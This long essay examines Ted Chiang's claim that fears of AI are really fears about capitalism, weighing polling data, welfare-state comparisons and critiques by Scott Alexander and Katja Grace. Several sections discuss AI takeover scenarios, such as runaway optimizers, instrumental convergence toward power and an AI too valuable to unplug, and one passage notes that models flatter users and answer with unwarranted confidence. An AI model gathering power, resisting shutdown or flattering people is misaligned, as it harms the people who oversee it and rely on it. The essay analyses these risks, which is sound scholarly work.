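# Ted Chiang's claim that fears of AI are really fears of capitalism

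## What Chiang said and what the claim means

Ted Chiang is an American science fiction writer whose stories have won four Hugo and four Nebula awards, the best-known prizes in the genre. One of them became the film *Arrival* (2016). He also writes essays about computing for *The New Yorker*, and a 2023 TIME profile, *Ted Chiang*, ranked him among the sharpest critics of AI and of the companies that build it. On 30 March 2021, he told Ezra Klein on the *New York Times* podcast *The Ezra Klein Show* that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism." People have quoted the line ever since, but they mean different things by it.

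Klein asked Chiang whether people should fear superintelligent AI that can replicate itself, according to *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, a notice from the University of Notre Dame, where Chiang was then artist in residence. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. People who fear one worry mainly about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Their usual example of failure is the runaway optimizer, an imagined AI that is given a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips or growing strawberries, and pursues it until it has destroyed everything else. This failure doesn't require greed, since the AI's owner could be a charity.

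The weblog kottke.org reprinted Chiang's answer at length in a post headed *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. In it, he extended his claim about AI to most fears of any technology, which he described as fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us". He said technology and capitalism are so entangled that people struggle to tell them apart, and guessed that people would fear new technology much less in a world that worked like Denmark. Under American capitalism, he said, people worry that a technology will take their jobs and make their lives harder because corporations will see it as a way to raise profits and cut costs. Chiang argued that such unemployment is "not intrinsic to that technology" and that the pressure to lay people off comes from capitalism. He accepted that not all technology would be benign even in a kinder economy. But he thinks people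 could then judge a technology by its own merits and drawbacks, which they can hardly do while they assume that capitalism will always exist.

Chiang uses "capitalism" narrowly, to mean an arrangement in which people with money profit from the work of others and hold power over them. He explained this usage two years later, in a passage that Damiani (2023) reproduces in *Critical Readings in AI*. He objects above all to the growing concentration of wealth, though he leaves open whether this concentration is inherent to capitalism. He does not object to selling things at market prices, which people do under many economic systems. In the interview, his main example is the United States, and he has in mind companies that use technology to cut costs and raise profits at the expense of workers and the public.

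### Three readings of one sentence

Chiang presented the claim as an inclination, beginning with "I tend to think", and gave no survey or other evidence about what people fear. He said "most" without naming the exceptions or making clear whether he was counting people or distinct worries. If he was counting people, he may well be right that the majority of those uneasy about AI are thinking of their livelihoods. If he was counting worries, the fear of a superintelligence is only one of them and a likely exception. Chiang could therefore be right about most fears even if his claim doesn't apply to the one Klein had raised.

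"Best understood as" is the most ambiguous phrase in the claim. It could mean that people who fear AI are actually picturing an employer or a technology company. Or it could mean that people ought to focus on capitalism, whatever they picture. A survey could test the first reading but not the second, because whether they should depends on where the danger really comes from.

Extending the claim to all technology also assumes that AI is one more in a long series of technologies that includes the power loom. People who fear a superintelligence think AI differs from the earlier ones because it might come to act on goals of its own, and Chiang doesn't argue against this in his answer. His wording also presupposes that someone turns the technology "against us", but a machine outside everyone's control has no user. The broader claim therefore fits a fear of layoffs very well but fits a fear of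 a runaway optimizer badly.

The claim can be read in three ways, which need separate names because evidence for one is often no evidence for another. The *fear reading* is that people who say they fear AI mostly fear what companies will do with it. The *danger reading* is that AI is dangerous mainly because of the economy that deploys it. The *dismissive reading* is that machines pose no separate danger, and that worrying about one is a mistake.

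Because people can be wrong about what threatens them, one reading can be true while another is false. If the public worried only about layoffs and overlooked a real problem with alignment, the fear reading would be true and the dismissive reading false. The danger reading would be true and the fear reading false if the public feared killer robots but employers caused all the actual harm. Because the danger reading includes the word "mainly", someone can accept it and still worry somewhat about the machines themselves.

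Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, come close to that last position. They quote Chiang's sentence and read it as a point about who controls the technology and how they could use it against everyone else. In their example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues, and market incentives decide which happens. But they also recognise problems that they call technological. AI systems mix up facts, lack context and can be fooled by stupid tricks, and these faults would affect a public clinic as much as a private one.

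Chiang's 2021 answer supports the fear reading most directly, since he was talking about fears. It also supports the danger reading, at least for jobs, because he blamed the threat to employment on cost-cutting rather than on the technology. It gives very little support to the dismissive reading. In it he didn't deny that a machine could be dangerous by itself, and his remark that technology would not all become benign counts against that reading. Klein had asked about the danger that the dismissive reading denies, but Chiang replied about jobs and profits, so readers could easily think he had settled the question.

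The programme's titles made that even easier. The episode first appeared as New York Times Opinion's *The Author Behind 'Arrival' Doesn't Fear AI*. The second half of that title, "Look at How We Treat Animals", refers to another theme of the conversation, that Chiang worries more about what people will do to AI than about what AI will do to people. Months later the same conversation was reissued as New York Times Opinion's *Best Of: Why Sci-Fi Legend Ted Chiang Fears Capitalism, Not A.I.* (2021). That title attributes to Chiang a fear he was describing in other people, and it omits his word "most". Anyone who knows the interview only by its second title has read something close to the dismissive reading, written by an editor and not by Chiang.

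Chiang doubts that superintelligence is coming, but he argues for this elsewhere and on other grounds. *The New Yorker* published his essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" on the day of the interview, and *Blinks* (2021), a notice in the science fiction magazine *Locus*, listed the two together. The essay is about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI program could design a better version of itself, which would design a better one again, and so on without end. Olsen reports that Chiang finds the idea less plausible the more closely he examines its assumptions, and according to the essay's subtitle, the singularity "will probably never come". In 2023 he told TIME that a computer making itself superintelligent is a really interesting idea for a story, but that hearing people discuss it as a real prospect was "just jarring".

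So Chiang's case for setting superintelligence aside is a forecast about what computers can do. It doesn't depend on any view of capitalism, and it could be wrong without affecting the remark he made to Klein. If machines do learn to improve themselves, people who fear for their jobs will still be afraid of their employers, but Chiang will have lost his reason for not worrying about the runaway optimizer.

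### From fear to danger

Klein returned to the sentence in a 2023 column. Chiang restated the claim himself in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, published in *The New Yorker* on 4 May that year. The essay begins with the metaphors that people choose for AI. One is the genie who grants wishes. Another, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used, is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for but not what he wanted. The Midas story illustrates the alignment problem. Chiang instead compares AI to a management-consulting firm such as McKinsey & Company.

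The weblog kottke.org quotes Chiang's comparison of AI to McKinsey in *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism* and presents it as an expansion of the 2021 remark. In Chiang's account, McKinsey helped make mass layoffs a normal way of raising share prices and executive pay, and the drug maker Purdue Pharma used the firm to work out how to "turbocharge" its sales of OxyContin during the opioid epidemic. Part of what such a firm sells is cover. A manager who wants to do something that will hurt people, but doesn't want the blame, can hire consultants to recommend it and then claim to have followed independent, expert advice. A company can use AI in the same way by claiming that it merely followed "the algorithm", although it commissioned the algorithm itself. Chiang makes the point about AI in what he calls its "current rudimentary form", and even a fairly stupid program would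 provide cover just as well if people outside the company took it for an expert.

The essay also discusses alignment, in a passage that *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) reproduces. Chiang thinks that even an entirely obedient AI that repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions could do as much harm as McKinsey has done, because the harm would come from the instructions. He also thinks that building an AI that offers only solutions good for society wouldn't help, because large companies would choose a product that did more for shareholder value, just as they hire McKinsey over a kinder consultancy.

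This is a good argument against the view that alignment is all we need, because it shows that an obedient AI can do great harm in the wrong hands. But it doesn't rule out harm from a disobedient AI, and the step about competition could even be used to argue the other way. If companies choose software by what it does for shareholders, they have a motive to skip the patient checking that Chiang's imaginary program performs whenever that checking requires money or time.

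In 2021 Chiang was talking about what people feel, but in a later essay he makes a claim about what AI does. As NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, relays it, AI is "dangerous inasmuch as it increases the power of capitalism". "Inasmuch as" can mean "because" or "to the extent that". In the second, stricter sense, AI would pose no danger apart from capitalism, and the danger reading of Chiang's claim would include the dismissive one. Just before this, Chiang says he is "not very convinced by claims" that AI threatens humanity because it might develop goals of its own and stop people from turning it off, which expresses doubt but not denial. He replaces the paperclip doomsday with one in which corporations equipped with AI ruin the environment and the working class to benefit their shareholders, an idea that goes back to an essay he wrote for BuzzFeed in 2017.

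The 2023 essay therefore supports the danger reading, and a cautious version of the dismissive reading, much better than the interview does. Writers who quote the 2021 sentence to support either reading usually rely, knowingly or not, on what Chiang wrote later.

Chiang later went further on alignment, telling Crockett (2025) in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* that he dislikes the phrase "the alignment problem" because he doubts that it names anything beyond the old problems of how to be a good person and how to build a good society. He described two cases. In one, an AI surpasses people at accomplishing tasks and does exactly what its owner, the oil company ExxonMobil, tells it to do. In the other, an AI does what is best for the world whatever its owner says, and Chiang cannot think of a corporation that would buy it. The dilemma is a good argument against the hope that a technical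 fix would make everything all right. But it omits the case that most worries alignment researchers, in which the AI does neither what its owner says nor what is good for the world.

Chiang's position also changed, more subtly, on whether technology can be separated from capitalism. In 2021 he held that the harm was not intrinsic to the technology, and he wanted to be able to judge technology apart from capitalism. He seemed less sure in the 2023 essay, where he wrote that if nobody can find ways for AI to reduce the concentration of wealth, it becomes hard to call AI a neutral technology. In August 2025 he still spoke as if the two could be separated. Capitalism aims to turn the whole world into a widget factory and AI is a powerful tool for doing so, he said in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), but the humanities might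 "wrest the technology from the hands of capitalism" and find other uses for it.

By October 2026 Chiang sounded less hopeful. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, a newsletter piece of 30 October, the science fiction writer Charlie Jane Anders describes hearing him quote a 2024 essay by Ali Alkhatib on a panel and asking him about it afterwards. Alkhatib argues that AI is a political artifact "through and through", a project to shift authority from individuals towards centralized structures of power. Chiang told Anders that he finds this view very useful. He observed that boosters call AI a mere tool, like a hammer, but also promise that it will transform the world as no hammer could. He returned to the question in his McKinsey essay of whether AI can do anything except "sharpen the knife blade of capitalism". He said it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labor, and "very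 hard to see how AI helps labor against capital".

If Alkhatib is right, the separation Chiang wished for in 2021 may not be possible, because nobody can examine AI apart from its politics. The diagnosis also now extends beyond capitalism, since centralized structures of power include governments, and some of the most centralized governments have not been capitalist.

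## Would people fear AI less in a world run like Denmark?

Chiang supported his claim with a thought experiment. In the answer that kottke.org reprinted in *Ted Chiang*, he asked how much people would fear AI, or any other technology, if the entire world ran on the principles of a Scandinavian country. Everyone would have health care and child care, college might be free, and there might be some version of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every person whether or not they work. (Denmark pays no such income, so the imagined world is a little more generous than the real country.) Chiang thought people in such a world would worry "much, much less than we do now".

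According to this argument, a new technology usually hurts people when a company adopts it and needs fewer staff. The workers who are laid off lose their wages and, in the United States, often their health insurance. In a world run like Denmark, the state would provide much of what they lost, so they would have less reason to fear a layoff or the machine that might cause one. The machine is the same in both worlds and only the economy differs, so it seems that people were afraid of the economy.

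Even if people would fear AI less in a country run like Denmark, it wouldn't follow that they fear only capitalism. People fear a serious illness less where hospitals are free because they don't have to worry about the bill, but they still fear the illness. In the same way, the Denmark test can at best measure how much of the fear of AI is economic, which depends on how far the fear would fall.

Chiang left room for this. His concession that technology would not all become benign means that he expected some fear to remain.

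The fear of a runaway optimizer would almost certainly remain, because a safety net doesn't protect people from a machine that could kill them. Someone who fears human extinction should be just as afraid in Denmark as in the United States, unless a kinder economy would also make such a machine less likely. The comparison with Denmark works well as a test of fears about livelihoods because a safety net protects them.

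### Denmark has capitalists too

An obvious objection is that Denmark is a market economy, with private companies, a stock exchange and billionaires. Danish employers buy machines to cut costs, as American ones do. Danish policy combines firing rules that are loose by European standards with generous unemployment benefits and retraining. If people would fear AI much less under that arrangement, the benefits would be the reason, since Denmark is still capitalist. A critic could say that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about weak safety nets, which a government could strengthen without changing who owns anything.

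The best reply begins with Chiang's wording. He blamed "the mode of capitalism that the U.S practices", which excludes many market economies. Capitalism in his narrow sense is largely the power that people with money hold over those who work for them. A safety net reduces that power as well as making layoffs less harmful. A nurse whose health insurance doesn't depend on her employer can quit, and an employer whose staff can quit has to consider them more when it introduces a new machine. On this view, Danish benefits limit capitalism, so the test does point to capitalism after all.

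This is a fair defence, but it narrows Chiang's claim to American capitalism. It also fits poorly with his complaint that people assume they will never escape capitalism, since Denmark is capitalist too.

A safety net also protects some people better than others. Suppose the medical practice that Schneier and Sanders imagine is in Denmark, and its managers use the AI assistant to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The doctors who lose their jobs keep their health care and draw unemployment benefits, so they had less to fear. But those benefits don't compensate the patients, who still get a fifth of the attention they could have had.

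Schneier and Sanders are probably right that market incentives decide how managers in a private practice use the assistant. But the managers of a tax-funded clinic with a fixed budget and a long waiting list would face much the same temptation, so ending the profit motive wouldn't be enough to remove it.

Their wider aim is to sort AI's problems into technological and economic ones. The economic problems they list are whether AI benefits people broadly, who pays for the energy, how much it damages the environment, and whether AI companies take content and revenue from publishers. They describe these as questions of incentives in a capitalist system. They class the muddled facts and gullibility already mentioned as technological problems, along with flattery and false confidence. Developers have worked hard on some of these faults, and models now stay within their guardrails better than they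 did. But models still flatter people far more than other people do, and they tend to answer confidently even when they lack evidence.

Flattery is hard to classify as a problem of either technology or capitalism. Schneier and Sanders call it technological, yet they also write that developers choose to train models that please users. If they are right about the cause, flattery is a technical fault that companies leave in place for commercial reasons. Energy use is mixed too, since making a model more efficient is an engineering problem, while companies decide to retrain models constantly at the largest possible scale. Schneier and Sanders accept that technology and capitalism influence each other, but they separate the two because they think society can make independent choices about each. This is close to Chiang's hope of judging technology apart from capitalism.

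### What Americans say they fear

Surveys can test Chiang's premise that people mostly worry about what companies will do to them, but they can't show how people would feel in the world he imagines.

Fear for jobs is widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, 71% said AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% said it will lead to more (*More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll in March 2026, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

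But people can expect job losses without fearing them. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 63% of people aged 65 and over expect fewer jobs, although most Americans of that age have retired. Fewer people worry about their own work. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

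Poll questions about who controls AI come closer to what Chiang had in mind. In March, Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent their interests. Only 5% said yes and 47% said no, up from 37% a year earlier, while nearly everyone else didn't know enough to say (Quinnipiac University Poll trend figures, 2026). By September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is good evidence for the fear reading, because many Americans distrust the people who own the technology and would presumably distrust them if they sold a different product.

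The same September poll contains the most direct comparison between fear of people and fear of machines. Quinnipiac asked adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. This gives Chiang's claim some support, but a human who uses AI to do harm could be a terrorist, a swindler or a general as easily as a chief executive, so 52% is an upper limit on the share who put companies first. The 33% is also too large a group to treat as an exception to his claim, since it is almost two in five of those who chose one or the other.

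Many Americans hold both fears. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes another question from the poll: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), slightly more than the share who expect fewer jobs. But it takes little to be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen, and the question doesn't specify how it would happen. Someone who imagines a terrorist using AI to design a virus would say they were concerned without fearing the AI itself. Quinnipiac also asked the question soon after warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news.

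Other polls suggest that people do picture machines out of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a poll across several countries that GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, the most common concerns included job loss, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control, and many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on AP-NORC Center interviews with 2,140 US adults in late September. About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and a similar share wanted the same for keeping AI under human control.

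These answers give the fear reading mixed support. If Chiang meant the fears most people have, he may be right, since distrust of AI's owners and the expectation of job losses are both common. But the fear of losing control of AI is too common to dismiss as a concern of only a few engineers. His claim about most fears of *any* technology has somewhat weaker support. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 76% of Americans are concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, which doesn't require a profit motive. The figure deserves some caution, because YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone can join, and Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased.

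Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A fear that people report to a pollster may play little part in the rest of their lives. This weakens the evidence that people fear extinction, but it also weakens the evidence that they fear for their jobs, since people who expect mass layoffs could also have named AI as an issue and mostly didn't.

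### Are people in strong welfare states less afraid?

The Nordic countries are the closest to Chiang's imaginary world, and the best figures on them come from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions. They asked how worried people were "that in the next 10 years machines, computer programmes, and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" would take over many human jobs. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the answers of roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, about 60% were very or somewhat worried, compared with about 68% in the United States and about 43% in Finland, which was near the bottom.

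Chiang would predict this large gap of 25 points. But Finland's 43% is nearly two thirds of the American figure, so even if its welfare state explained the whole gap, most of the American worry would remain. "Much, much less" looks like an exaggeration. Denmark, Sweden and Iceland also took part, and Finland may not be typical of them. Lithuania also ranks near the bottom for worry, though it spends little on social protection by European standards, so a country can evidently be calm about AI without a Nordic safety net.

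Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest is among people who live in the same country. A welfare system that covers everyone alike can only help explain the differences between countries, so it could account for at most a small part of why one person fears AI and another doesn't. This counts against the view that safety nets determine how frightened people are. It counts less against Chiang's broader claim, because all 29 countries have market economies. If capitalism frightened people equally in all of them, comparing them would not reveal it.

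In the same survey, 57% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half said they would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. These questions have little to do with employers. People who dislike those ideas are presumably worried about a crash or a surgical error, which is a fear of the technology itself. Nearly as many people are uneasy about machines that might fail as are worried about machines that take jobs.

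There is less evidence on general attitudes in the Nordic countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more excited or more concerned. In Sweden 22% were more excited than concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey, compared with 10% in the United States, according to an article that Gondola reposted. But the share was 9% in Canada, which has had public health insurance for decades. In Italy, which has a national health service, 50% were mainly concerned, the same share as in the United States.

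Pew's next international survey, conducted in 37 countries, also gives little support to the idea that public health care makes people less afraid of AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in almost every country, more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. Australia and South Korea, which both provide health coverage to everyone, had the highest share expecting job losses, at 76% each, ahead of the United States at 71%, according to a Russian news summary, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Concern about AI in daily life has also been growing among young people in several countries, including Sweden.

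Still, asking people whether they expect job losses is a poor way to test the Denmark comparison. Chiang never suggested that a safety net would save jobs. In the world he imagines, people could expect AI to eliminate many jobs and not mind much, so a high figure in Australia doesn't refute him. The pollsters didn't ask how bad a layoff would be, which they would need to do to test his claim.

Regional differences in nervousness about AI count against Chiang's claim. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, finds people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI than people in Asia and Latin America, where safety nets are mostly weaker. On average across the countries, about half of respondents say products that use AI make them nervous, and about half say such products excite them. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% are nervous in Britain,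 where the National Health Service treats patients free of charge, and places Britain in an anxious group with the other English-speaking countries.

The greater worry about AI in English-speaking countries could support Chiang's claim. Britain, Australia and Canada have public health care, but their economies otherwise resemble America's more than Denmark's. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries that also found this divide. 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in the seven continental European countries. But English speakers also share news, films and social media, and may simply be picking up the worry from one another.

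Comparisons like these can't separate such explanations, because countries that differ in welfare also differ in income, trust in government, and exposure to AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey, people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Office workers in a rich country may worry more simply because current AI does office work. Finns trust their institutions unusually strongly, which could calm them whether or not they ever received welfare benefits. The interviews for the 29-country survey also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so people in some countries answered before they had much experience of AI and others long afterwards.

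Better polling of Danes would still not fully test Chiang's claim, because he imagined the *entire world* run on Scandinavian lines. Danes today share a world with American capitalism, may work for American companies, and use AI that American companies built. If they turned out to be nearly as frightened as Americans, Chiang could answer that they have good reason to be.

Researchers could test Chiang's claim better by comparing people within one country, since nearly all the variation in fear of AI is within countries. Some American workers would lose their health insurance if they were laid off, while others would keep it, for instance because a spouse's employer covers them. If Chiang is right, workers who would keep their insurance should fear AI noticeably less than workers with the same jobs and pay who would lose it.

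## Is superintelligence a portrait of the corporation?

The comparison with Denmark can't explain why anyone fears a runaway optimizer, but Chiang had already offered an explanation in his December 2017 BuzzFeed essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. The essay begins with Elon Musk's example of such an optimizer, a strawberry-picking AI that keeps redesigning itself until it has covered the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, and he asks why a surprising number of technologists don't.

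Chiang argues that technologists imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they are used to companies that behave that way. The strawberry-picking AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, as he thinks every technology start-up wishes it could. Nobody can turn the AI off, just as hardly anybody regulated the internet companies. He argues that people could just as well imagine a superintelligence as a benevolent genie, or as a mathematician who proves theorems too abstract for humans to follow. Technologists imagine a ruthless business instead, and he concludes that they have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

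Chiang's argument depends on insight, a term from psychology for recognising one's own condition, as when people with a mental illness know that they are ill. The strawberry-picking AI can solve problems that no human can, but it never steps back to ask whether its course is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Chiang found this odd until he realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them may be capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and pushes them to accept the market's judgement of what is good.

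Chiang accuses technologists of attributing their own traits to AI without noticing, which is projection, though he doesn't use the word. He thinks their fear is sincere. He rejects the theory that Google and Facebook spread the fear to distract people from the sale of their data, because Mark Zuckerberg, who had much to gain from such a distraction, was complacent about AI. He doesn't ask anyone to abandon capitalism, only to "rethink the way they practice it". Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) made him sound more radical by putting the blame on "predatory capitalism".

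Zuckerberg's calm is also hard to reconcile with Chiang's explanation. Facebook is one of Chiang's main examples of a company that grows without regard for the damage it causes. If running such a company led people to imagine a monstrous AI, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened.

### Does the resemblance count against the danger?

In an early reply on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agrees that the imagined AI resembles a company and explains why it should. Companies optimize for money, evolution for reproduction and politics for electability, and all three ignore most of what people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would probably also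 know what people value and have no reason to act on it. If Alexander is right, technologists could have arrived at the strawberry-fields scenario by thinking about optimization, without projecting capitalism onto AI.

He also objects that a resemblance is not evidence against a danger. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. Chiang's comparison may even be a reason to worry more about AI, because Chiang argues that a powerful organisation with a narrow goal can do great harm even when the people in it know better.

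As a psychiatrist, Alexander is wary of diagnosing projection in people he barely knows. He describes the kind of patient who says she thinks her husband hates their children. Amateur therapists tell her that she must secretly hate the children herself, and are then shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. Anyone can make up such a story about any belief, as Alexander shows by suggesting that physicists invented black holes because star physicists suck up all the university funding.

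Alexander's last objection is historical. The worry about superintelligence came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. This objection is weaker than Alexander believes, because Chiang was asking why technologists find the idea convincing, and people can adopt an idea for reasons its inventors didn't have. But the idea also convinced philosophers and physicists who had never run a start-up. Whatever convinced them could have convinced the technologists too, so there is little need to explain the technologists' belief as projection.

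Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. A commenter called komponisto took Chiang to be arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is. Using that argument to show that AI is safe would require assuming that capitalism is safe, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another commenter suggested worrying about both AI and capitalism.

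This reading fits the end of the essay, where Chiang asks companies to behave better than the AIs they fear, but it fits other passages badly. Chiang writes that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division, and that the sincerity of the fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He does dismiss the danger, but in passing and with little argument. His criticism of companies doesn't depend on that dismissal and is the stronger part of the essay.

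Chiang's claim that a superintelligence could as easily be a harmless mathematician also needs more support than he gives it. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that a machine that cared only about proving theorems would have a reason to turn human bodies into extra brainpower. The general idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that many different goals give an AI the same reason to gather resources and power. In AI Impacts' 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace doubts that this idea is enough to establish a danger. She gives the example that she would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but it would be so hard to do that the plan is laughable. Whether a takeover would be worthwhile for an AI depends on how easy it would be, which Grace considers an open question. Chiang's mathematician might therefore be harmless,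 but technologists had a reason to imagine something worse.

### Where companies and machines differ

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists the differences that matter for safety. A company far surpasses any individual at work it can divide among many people, such as designing an airliner, but it thinks no faster than its employees. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. An AI could think much faster than people do. It could also run more copies of itself on additional computers, and the copies would cooperate perfectly, whereas a company has to hire strangers and persuade them to work together. An AI might also rewrite the methods by which it thinks, which a company can't do with its managers' brains.

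Companies also consist of people, which limits what they will do, whereas a runaway optimizer would have no human members to hold it back. Tobacco companies have behaved appallingly, but their employees would still object to a plan that would kill them. Executives can be lazy or afraid of prison, and they have to deal with rival companies, governments and public opinion.

Most of these differences would make a superintelligence more dangerous than a company, so the fact that companies already behave like this doesn't show that machines pose no separate danger. The differences also don't show that anyone can build a superintelligence, because Arbital is describing a hypothetical machine and assumes many of its powers. Arbital calls it "derailing" to argue that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable.

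Grace makes better use of the comparison than Chiang does. She concludes that the standard argument for AI being a threat to humanity proves too much, because it also applies to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, such as maximizing revenue, that differ from what people want, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should be about to take control of the future, yet most people think they cause serious problems that humanity can survive.

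The obvious reply is that corporations are slower and less unified than a superintelligence would be, and are full of humans. Grace anticipates this and answers that the argument for AI risk must then mention these differences, because it doesn't work without them. That is fair, so people who fear a superintelligence must show that machines could become fast, well coordinated and good at improving themselves.

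*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Grace should also have considered governments, the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have brought disaster on their own people. Corporations may look safe partly because governments would never let them keep nuclear weapons. The author isn't sure whether the record of governments supports the argument for AI risk overall, but that record is clearly less reassuring than the record of corporations. It also suggests that corporations behave tolerably when something stronger can restrain them, and there might be nothing stronger to restrain a superintelligence.

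Others use corporations to make the fear of AI more believable. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* answers the common assumption that someone could simply unplug a dangerous AI. It argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

### Can computers make themselves smarter?

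Chiang's 2017 essay supports the dismissive reading only if nobody will build a machine capable enough to escape human control. In 2017 he only sketched a case for that premise. AlphaGo Zero had just taught itself to play Go better than anyone in the world, but he noted that its methods weren't useful for physical tasks and that a robot able to cook scrambled eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off. He argued for the premise more fully in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", his *New Yorker* essay of March 2021.

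According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, Chiang compares the intelligence explosion to an ontological argument, which tries to prove God exists from the definition of God. The comparison suggests that people have defined a self-improving machine without showing that one is possible. Chiang also asks how far anyone can optimize a system for every possible situation at once, including situations it has never encountered. He accepts that some improvement is possible, but says an explosion implies essentially no limit. This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that improves forever, but a machine could still be dangerous if it got well beyond human ability and then stopped improving. Grace guesses there is a lot of room above human ability, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

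Chiang does think that human civilization as a whole improves itself recursively, though no individual does, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, a mostly sympathetic response. Grace argues similarly that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans, because the American inherits what earlier people discovered. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

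So a single program slightly cleverer than its designers would probably not outpace humanity. But developers can run thousands of copies, and if the copies share what they learn, they could become something like a scientific community. Grace thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. If she is right, Chiang's point about civilization doesn't support his conclusion, which depends instead on how good AI systems are at research.

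*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this. It gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them so that differences in programming skill wouldn't distort the comparison. The paper then compared each model with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that on average it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

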